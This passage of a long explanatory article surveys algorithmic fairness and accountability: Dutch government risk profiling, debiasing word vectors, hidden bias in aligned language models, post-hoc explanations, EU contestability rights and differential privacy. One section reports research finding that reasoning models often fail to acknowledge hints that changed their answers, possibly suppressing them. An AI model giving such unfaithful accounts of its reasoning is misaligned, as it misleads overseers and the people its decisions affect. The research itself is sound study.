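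Dutch critics have since moved from asking how to correct these systems to asking whether the government should have them. In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on government risk profiling and an immediate halt to it until the ban is in place (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). A state commission (Staatscommissie) found that the law sets too few limits on profiling and that officials often present it as a technical choice, with no explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable. Many officials do not know the national guidance on algorithms or find it too complex, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026).

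Investigations can also be unfair after the stage Smart Check was built for. In October 2026 Dutch media reported that the national benefits agency UWV fined people with bicultural surnames more often and more heavily. The agency's head apologised for discriminatory remarks by some employees, but UWV maintained that the analysis behind the reports did not yet support any conclusions (Hart van Nederland, *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV*, 2026).

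De Zwart had asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Since 2022 the national benefits service has used a similar model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of them found by the model. A wrong flag should mean only an unnecessary offer of help. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious flaws, including that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The service was still using the model in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

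## Removing bias from language models

Smart Check made one kind of decision, so Amsterdam could count the people it wrongly flagged. A language model is harder to check. It learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and people use it to answer questions, write references or screen job applicants. Group metrics compare decisions, and the developer can't know in advance which decisions a model will influence. Researchers have therefore tried to remove bias from the model before anyone uses it.

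### Subtracting gender from words

Researchers first tried to remove bias from word vectors, which language software used for years before today's models. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program calculates these numbers from which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to…".

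In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic produced the sexist analogy in their title. Their vectors came from Google News articles, which one might expect to contain little gender bias because professional journalists wrote many of them. They worried about uses such as web search, where a search engine using these vectors might rank John's page above Mary's for "computer science" even if the two students' pages differed only in their names.

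Their remedy starts by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", which gives a direction that represents gender. (In practice they combined ten such pairs, because single words have quirks. "Man", for instance, is also a verb.) How far a word lies along this direction measures its association with men or women. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", the method removes that part of the vector:

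new vector = w − (w · g)g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g is the size of the word's component along g. The method then stretches the new vector back to a standard length. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

Ten American crowd workers rated each of 150 "she" and "he" analogies generated from the vectors. At least half the raters saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and in 6% after it. The corrected vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests of word meaning. Some people would argue for correcting society instead of its word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues replied that software should at least not amplify society's bias, and that correcting the software might help in a small way.

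Subtracting the gender component can miss some bias, as an example with two numbers per word shows. The first number is the gender component, which is negative for words closer to "she" and positive for words closer to "he". The second reflects some other pattern in the text, such as how often the word appears near words about looking after people.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) |
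| receptionist | (−3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| engineer | (3, −2) | (0, −2) |
| captain | (4, −3) | (0, −3) |

After the subtraction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still 1 unit from "receptionist" and 6 from "captain", so anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can guess that "receptionist" did too. Stretching the vectors back to a standard length would not change this grouping.

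### What the subtraction left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for this effect in the real corrected vectors. They took the 500 words that originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original leaning of 99.9% of the words with the original vectors and 92.5% with the corrected ones, while guessing would give about 50%. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before the correction and 88.9% after it. With vectors from a rival method, which tried to keep gender out during training, the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

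Bolukbasi and colleagues had set the gender component to zero, as they intended. But that component was an indicator of the bias, which also lay in how thousands of supposedly neutral words clustered together. The correction hardly changed those clusters. A program that learns from a company's past hiring could therefore still pick up a preference for words typical of men's résumés, even if "he" and "she" never appeared in them.

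Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a hiring program, and their percentages probably overstate how much stereotype was left. The words that leaned most female included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which a program could group by subject even if every stereotype had disappeared. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also noticed the problem, which they called indirect bias, and the correction reduced it in the example they checked. Before the correction, the five occupations most associated with softball as opposed to football included "receptionist" and "waitress". Afterwards they included "infielder" and "major leaguer" instead. Gonen and Goldberg measured the effect across the whole vocabulary, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had not done.

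Other methods can remove more bias than subtraction. Adversarial debiasing trains a second program, the adversary, to guess a word's gender component from its vector, and penalises the first program whenever the vectors help the adversary. Gonen and Goldberg expected this to be as superficial as subtraction but did not test it. Kenna tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021) and found that clustering accuracy fell to 66%, compared with 88.9% after subtraction. However, the vectors covered only 1,312 words, all from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Kenna also did not report whether the vectors were still useful, which matters because scrambling their numbers would also make words hard to sort by gender.

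### Does alignment hide bias too?

Today's language models compute a different vector for a word each time it appears, depending on the surrounding words, so there is no fixed list of vectors to correct. Developers rely largely on further training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model trained this way to follow instructions and avoid harmful output is called an aligned model.

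Researchers distinguish explicit bias in language models, which appears when a question openly concerns a social group, from implicit bias, which appears when the question doesn't raise the issue directly. If alignment resembles the 2016 subtraction, it should reduce explicit bias, which the people rating answers can easily spot, but leave much of the implicit bias in place.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying dialect without mentioning race. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English or standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". Some of the texts came in pairs that differed only in dialect. The models then had to predict something about the writer.

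In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

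To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored each model's most likely adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For questions that named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For texts in African American English, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice, though here the gap widened only because open prejudice fell. They suggest that hidden prejudice did not improve because common feedback datasets had no examples teaching a model to treat African American English and standard American English alike.

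These percentages don't predict verdicts, because no court would convict someone based on one tweet. But an employer might well feed applicants' social-media posts into screening software. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so it would be useful to know whether newer ones still react to dialect this way.

### Sorting words into groups

Psychologists study implicit bias in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs words with social groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted it for eight aligned models. A prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is

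bias = (share of group a's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group b's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 1 means complete stereotyping, 0 means none and −1 means complete reversal. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Given "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1. Yet on a standard test of explicit bias, GPT-4 had answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly by saying there was not enough information.

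Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues then asked the models to make related decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for a job as an executive and which for a job as a secretary. These decisions also tended to follow stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the secretary's job for the Black candidate.

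The bias was weaker when the prompts used African names instead of "black" and "white", which are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Llama 3, an open model from Meta that researchers can examine before and after alignment. In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment cut agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the word-sorting task, where an unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time, alignment raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

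Their explanation is that the aligned model reads "black" as a colour unless the prompt makes race obvious, so what it learned about avoiding racism has no effect. Two results support this. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the rate was nearly the same, at 93.6%. When it used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, a mild bias in the opposite direction.

### Changing a model from the inside

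Sun and colleagues also looked for the effect inside a smaller version of Llama 3. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent a word. They copied the numbers for "black" and "white" from the word-sorting task into a prompt that asked whether an unnamed term meant race or colour. This made "colour" more likely in the aligned model, while "race" was slightly more likely in the unaligned one.

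They then tried to reduce the bias by making race more prominent, the opposite of what Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with gender. First they took the numbers for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-sorting task. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Next they trained the model on 431 examples in which the two words clearly meant race. The table compares the results of training different layers.

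| Version of the smaller model | Biased word pairings | Agreement with biased statements | Responses that never gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| Early layers retrained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Late layers retrained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

Retraining the early layers worked best and did the least damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. This does not prove that awareness of race reduced the bias, because the training examples also contained statements about discrimination at work, which could have made the model more cautious in general. Inserting the numbers was a cleaner test, but it left the rate of biased pairings well above the 50% expected of an unbiased model. Letting a model reason before it answers may be an easier remedy, and it reduced biased word associations in some of the models studied in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively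 Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

It is also debatable how much the original result concerns race. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "unpleasant" may reflect an old association with darkness more than bias against Black people. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could take it as racial. That makes sense for text that people will read, but a job application usually reveals race through a name, and with names this bias disappeared. They therefore showed only that alignment can increase implicit bias when a word is ambiguous.

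### A weak case against newer models

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, make the broader claim that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it is not. They gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent, but their own tables do not support the conclusion. This makes it matter more that all the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety products and so has an interest in finding problems.

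In the most obvious test, models had to make choices such as which of two people from different castes should sit with the village elders. In all seven models, between 91% and 100% of the answers followed the stereotype. Four of the seven gave stereotyped answers more often, on average, on the explicit tests than on the implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 85% on the explicit tests and 47% on the implicit ones. These figures exclude refusals, which made up about 16% of responses to the caste-style choices. One model's score on that test is based on only 136 answers.

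Some of the supposedly implicit prompts also included an instruction to assign roles according to "common societal perceptions", so a model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction will count as biased. Kumar and colleagues may still be right that alignment hides some stereotypes, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

Their figures on refusals are more useful. The models refused 8.7% of fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste when the description was insulting, but only 1.0% when it was flattering. A model that refuses to call one caste polluted but readily calls another pure still reproduces the caste hierarchy, and people rating answers for offensiveness could easily miss this.

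### Do associations predict decisions?

Even a sound word-association test may reveal little about how a model will treat people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its practical use. Bai and colleagues report that their word test predicted decisions better than older vector-based measures, but they wrote the decision tasks to match the stereotypes in the word test, which would make a link easier to find.

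The comparison with human psychology is also shaky, because the original test relies on quick reactions, while a model chooses words. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave people a word-choice version about a Dutch street dialect and concluded that it mainly measured attitudes they would openly report. If so, calling a model's answers "implicit bias" may suggest a hidden attitude that the test can't detect even in people.

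The more direct approach is to give models a realistic decision and vary only the person's group. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 6,006 real American job advertisements. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They then asked each model whether to call the applicant for a phone interview.

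GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among big American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference.

For names on job applications, the bias against Black people disappeared or reversed. Gao and colleagues think alignment is the likely reason, but they did not compare any model before and after alignment. The trend over time also depends heavily on GPT-3.5, their only model from 2023. The results are hard to reconcile with *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, in which Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that alignment teaches models to give unbiased answers while biased associations continue to drive their decisions, and that many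 biases grow with each generation of models.

The two sides partly measure different things. Gao and colleagues had the models judge one applicant at a time, whereas Bai and colleagues made them choose between two people, because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal more bias. Employers judge applicants both ways. A name is also a much clearer signal of race than a dialect, so a model could treat applicants named Lakisha and Emily equally while still marking down someone who writes in African American English.

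A small preference for Black applicants is also only a partial success. Gao and colleagues object to unequal treatment in either direction, and by the displacement test, the disadvantage has moved to other applicants. The disadvantage is usually smaller than it was in GPT-3.5, but a few models could end up screening applicants for thousands of employers, so even a one-point gap would affect many people.

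Testing only a model's hiring decisions can give a misleading picture of its gender bias. Ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier study of real, anonymised résumés, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. But *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as better qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower salaries for the women they hired, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man.

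## Explanations of a model's decisions

Comparing thousands of hiring decisions can show that a model favours men or women, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. People in the European Union sometimes have a legal right to find out why a model rejected them. An Austrian woman tried to use this right after a mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

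### Four things called an explanation

Some models are simple enough for people to read, so they need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using three rules about age and the number of past crimes. A judge could apply these rules by hand.

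A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a finished model did, produced by a separate method that examines the model. People use these methods on black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. The explanation may be a list of the facts that counted most, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the result.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned $5,000 more". A program usually finds it by searching for the smallest change v to a person's data x such that

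decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Counterfactuals are also post-hoc, but they tell people the smallest change that would have altered the decision instead of how much each fact counted. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), they have become the standard way to help people understand decisions about themselves. They are easy to produce, work on any model and make sense to people with no training in statistics. But someone has to decide which change counts as smallest, and there is no obvious way to compare $5,000 more income with two more years in the same job.

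A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so the text does not necessarily describe what produced the answer, even though it looks like the most natural kind of explanation.

### Local approximation and Shapley values

A complicated model may behave quite simply if one looks only at people who resemble a particular applicant. The method LIME uses this idea. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and wants to borrow €10,000. LIME invents many applicants with slightly different figures, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the scores. With amounts in thousands of euros, it might find

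score ≈ 0.2 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × loan

LIME's formula gives this applicant a score of 0.3. For applicants similar to her, another €1,000 of income adds about 0.01 to the score, and another €1,000 of borrowing subtracts 0.02. The formula may be badly wrong for someone who earns €200,000. It also depends on how different the invented applicants can be, which whoever runs LIME chooses.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In the popular method SHAP, the players are the features, the facts that the model uses, and the winnings are the difference between this person's score and the average score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the credit that feature j receives:

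Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j, |J| is the number of features in J, and d is the total number of features. The value v(J) is the model's average score when the features in J are fixed at this person's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The last bracket is therefore the amount that j adds to the average score once the features in J are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in J come before j.

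A model with two features shows how this works.

| Features known | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.7 |
| Postcode | 0.6 |
| Income and postcode | 0.9 |

If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2. If it comes after postcode, it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The two orders count equally, so income is credited with the average, 0.25. Postcode adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it is credited with 0.15. The two credits add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

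The division is exact but easy to misread. Income's 0.25 measures how far this person's actual income moved her score from the average, and does not predict what a pay rise would do. Calculating v(J) also combines her figures with other people's, so the model may have to score unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years' work experience. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values.

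### Testing post-hoc explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took neural networks that recognise images and replaced their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, with random ones. They worked layer by layer, starting at the output. If a saliency map reflects what the network learned, it should change as the learning is erased. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomised.

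Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of each picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined this way might trust a network that had learned nothing about tumours.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task, so failing it on one task does not show that Guided BackProp is always useless. The paper's experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed the test. A method may therefore pick out what matters when a picture contains several objects, but merely trace the outline when it contains only one.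 A user looking at a single map cannot easily tell whether it shows what matters or just an outline.

Different methods also give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 American data scientists about their work with such tools, and 21 had run into disagreements. One had seen one method identify bankruptcy as a reason to deny a loan and another identify it as a reason against denial. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Both groups were small. Some disagreement is expected because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities, but a loan applicant still can't tell from conflicting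 explanations whether bankruptcy counted against her.

Günther and colleagues argue that better methods would not solve the problem, because an explanation of one decision gives too little information about a complicated model. Suppose a woman learns that she would have got a loan with €5,000 more income. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, it might approve her at €5,000 more, reject her at €6,000 more and approve her again at €7,000 more. The researchers call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways in which the model might treat other cases. They proved that several popular kinds of explanation are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. Shapley values, for instance, are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow. Real models may well be smoother than the worst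 case in the proof, but the person receiving the explanation has to know this before she can rely on it. A company could help by publishing evidence of how stable its model is. It could also abuse explanations, since many of the methods can be manipulated to make a model look harmless.

### Does a language model report its real reasons?

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought reports what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as the user's opinion, that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and an accurate chain of thought should mention the hint.

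*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. It used 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Across all models, it was 53.9% when the hint appealed to the user's opinion. Young cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

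A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

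A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in other respects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Otherwise it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the reasoning's influence depends on how difficult the task is. This can make the reasoning a less reliable explanation of decisions about people, because a model can reject a job application without the step-by-step work that a hard calculation requires. It could mark an applicant down for her dialect and still write a sensible paragraph about her lack of experience.

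Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model instead of relying on the model's own account, as Sun and colleagues did with Llama 3. Young mentions studies that look inside models for information missing from the written reasoning, and suggests that such methods could expose unfaithful explanations. So far they are tools for researchers who have access to a model's internals, which a rejected applicant does not.

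### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Many institutions give explanations to the official or doctor who makes the final decision, hoping this person will notice when the model is wrong. Experiments only modestly support that hope.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to judge from a table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, and most also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not measurably change participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) likewise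 found no benefit from showing people the important features, similar examples or both.

Expertise helps people a little in avoiding over-reliance on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the average rate of over-reliance was 66% among tutors and 75.5% among the others. When the label came with written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

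The most encouraging recent result is from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

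Their own figures make this doubtful. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the radiologists' improvement came from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for this. The advantage was not significant in the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this subset excludes the cases where the format was likely to matter most. When the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, with or without step-by-step reasoning. When the AI instead listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, they accepted a wrong first choice with a wrong justification 80% of the time.

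Saliency maps did better in an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, described in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025). Radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the maps than with the AI's prediction alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. One reason may be that radiologists can examine the spot a map points to, whereas someone who reads that a student will fail because he studies too little has nothing to check that against.

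### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks institutions should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her central argument is that a perfect explanation could replace the black box, so explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. She argues that if one explanation in ten is wrong and the user cannot tell which, the user cannot trust any of them.

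An explanation can accurately predict a model's results and still misdescribe how the model works. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so a method that imitates a model based on age and criminal record might report that a man is high-risk "because he is Black", although the model never used his race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of a version of this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, which did not depend on how COMPAS works.

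Rudin says the usual defence of black boxes, their greater accuracy, is a myth, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. The three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries independently, about 73% of 130-entry forms will have at least one error. And because COMPAS is secret, a judge may not realise that it leaves out how serious the current crime is. Rudin thinks black boxes persist partly because a company cannot charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that there are often many models of about equal accuracy, so a readable one may well be among them. People are less likely to look for a readable model if they already have a plausible explanation of the black box.

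Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from models they know to be simplified. In one experiment they cite, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This is a fair answer to the claim that explanations must be wrong, since a street map is useful even though it leaves out the hills. But people usually don't know what a post-hoc explanation leaves out, as they roughly do with a street map, and the stakes are higher when the explanation concerns a decision about a defendant.

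Rudin's argument is strongest for the systems she mostly discusses, which predict one outcome from a table of facts. No one has found three rules for reading an X-ray or writing a reference. Rudin maintains that engineers can also make image models somewhat readable, but a judge could not check such a model by hand. People can still miss mistakes in a readable model. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors. Amsterdam's Smart Check was readable too, and its bias still surprised the city. Even so, there is little reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is just as accurate.

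### An explanation is not a justification

The American hospital software that predicted costs could have provided a completely accurate explanation of its decisions. A sick Black patient might have learned that she did not qualify for extra care because her expected medical costs were low. That would have explained the decision but given her no reason to accept it, because the hospital should not have been ranking patients by cost.

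*Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises Henin and Le Métayer's argument that explanations and justifications differ in kind. An explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the question of whether an institution should use a model at all. To answer it, the institution needs evidence that the model is reliable for everyone it affects, as well as moral reasons for using it. They think the developers and the institution should have to provide this justification, since ordinary people cannot test a model's reliability themselves. Hagendorff is more sceptical, calling explainability an "empty" value that matters only as a means to other values.

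Explanations can help justify decisions. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a doctor who follows an AI's advice can defend her decision partly by citing the AI's explanation, provided she also knows how the company built and tested the system. Explanations are probably more useful for showing that a decision was wrong. An accurate explanation may be enough to discredit a bank's decision if it shows that the model rejected someone because of her postcode. But if the model rejected her because of her income, she still does not know whether it gave income the right weight, or whether a model should have made the decision.

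### What a person in Europe can demand

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Austrian dispute (case C-203/22) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The court said it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

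This right is stronger than many companies wanted, but it is only a right to information. The ruling did not get the woman her phone contract, and the Austrian court still had to settle her case. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can also contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, give their point of view and have a person review the case. The regulation gives very little detail on how contesting a decision should work.

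Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations give people weak grounds for challenging a decision. Suppose LIME shows an applicant that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances of approval. This looks absurd, and she may be right that the model has made a mistake. But the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among applicants like her, so the bank can admit this and still be right to reject her.

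They identify three better grounds for an applicant to challenge a rejection. She might show that the bank had a fact wrong, such as someone else's debt in her file, and that correcting it would reverse the decision. She might offer relevant evidence that the model never considered. Or she might learn that equally good models disagree about her. If 40 of 100 equally good models would approve her and 60 would reject her, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably already entitles people to this kind of evidence. To provide it, banks would have to train extra models and let applicants try out alternative figures, which costs money and may expose trade secrets. Huang and Grote also want to let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, so that an applicant could check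 whether a different postcode would have changed the result, rather than seeing only the one change the company selected.

Even good evidence is of limited use if nobody has to consider it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts an appeal body that cannot provide a remedy as a failure, just like having no appeal at all. An explanation alone can still help a rejected applicant learn what to change before she tries again, or help a journalist who collects many explanations find a pattern. But if the Austrian woman had learned that Dun & Bradstreet had confused her with somebody else, she would still have needed someone with the authority to correct the file and make the operator reconsider.

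## Privacy by mathematical guarantee

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million web searches for researchers to study, after replacing each user's name with a number. According to *Privacy and Data Based Research* (2014), user 4417749 had made hundreds of searches over three months, including "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". Reporters from the *New York Times* pieced the searches together and found the user, Thelma Arnold.

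Her searches described her life, so removing her name did not hide her. People have also been identified in other supposedly anonymous datasets when somebody matched the data with a second source. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) mentions the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts and the film ratings of a Netflix customer. Dwork argues that the publishers followed their own privacy rules, but that the rules were inadequate because they ignored what people might know from elsewhere. Nobody can list everything an outsider might know, so Dwork and three other computer scientists looked for a guarantee that would hold regardless, which they published in 2006.

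### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that answers questions about a dataset. The procedure must include some randomness, so that the same question can get slightly different answers. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains one extra person. A procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

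P(K(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D′) ∈ S)

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy.

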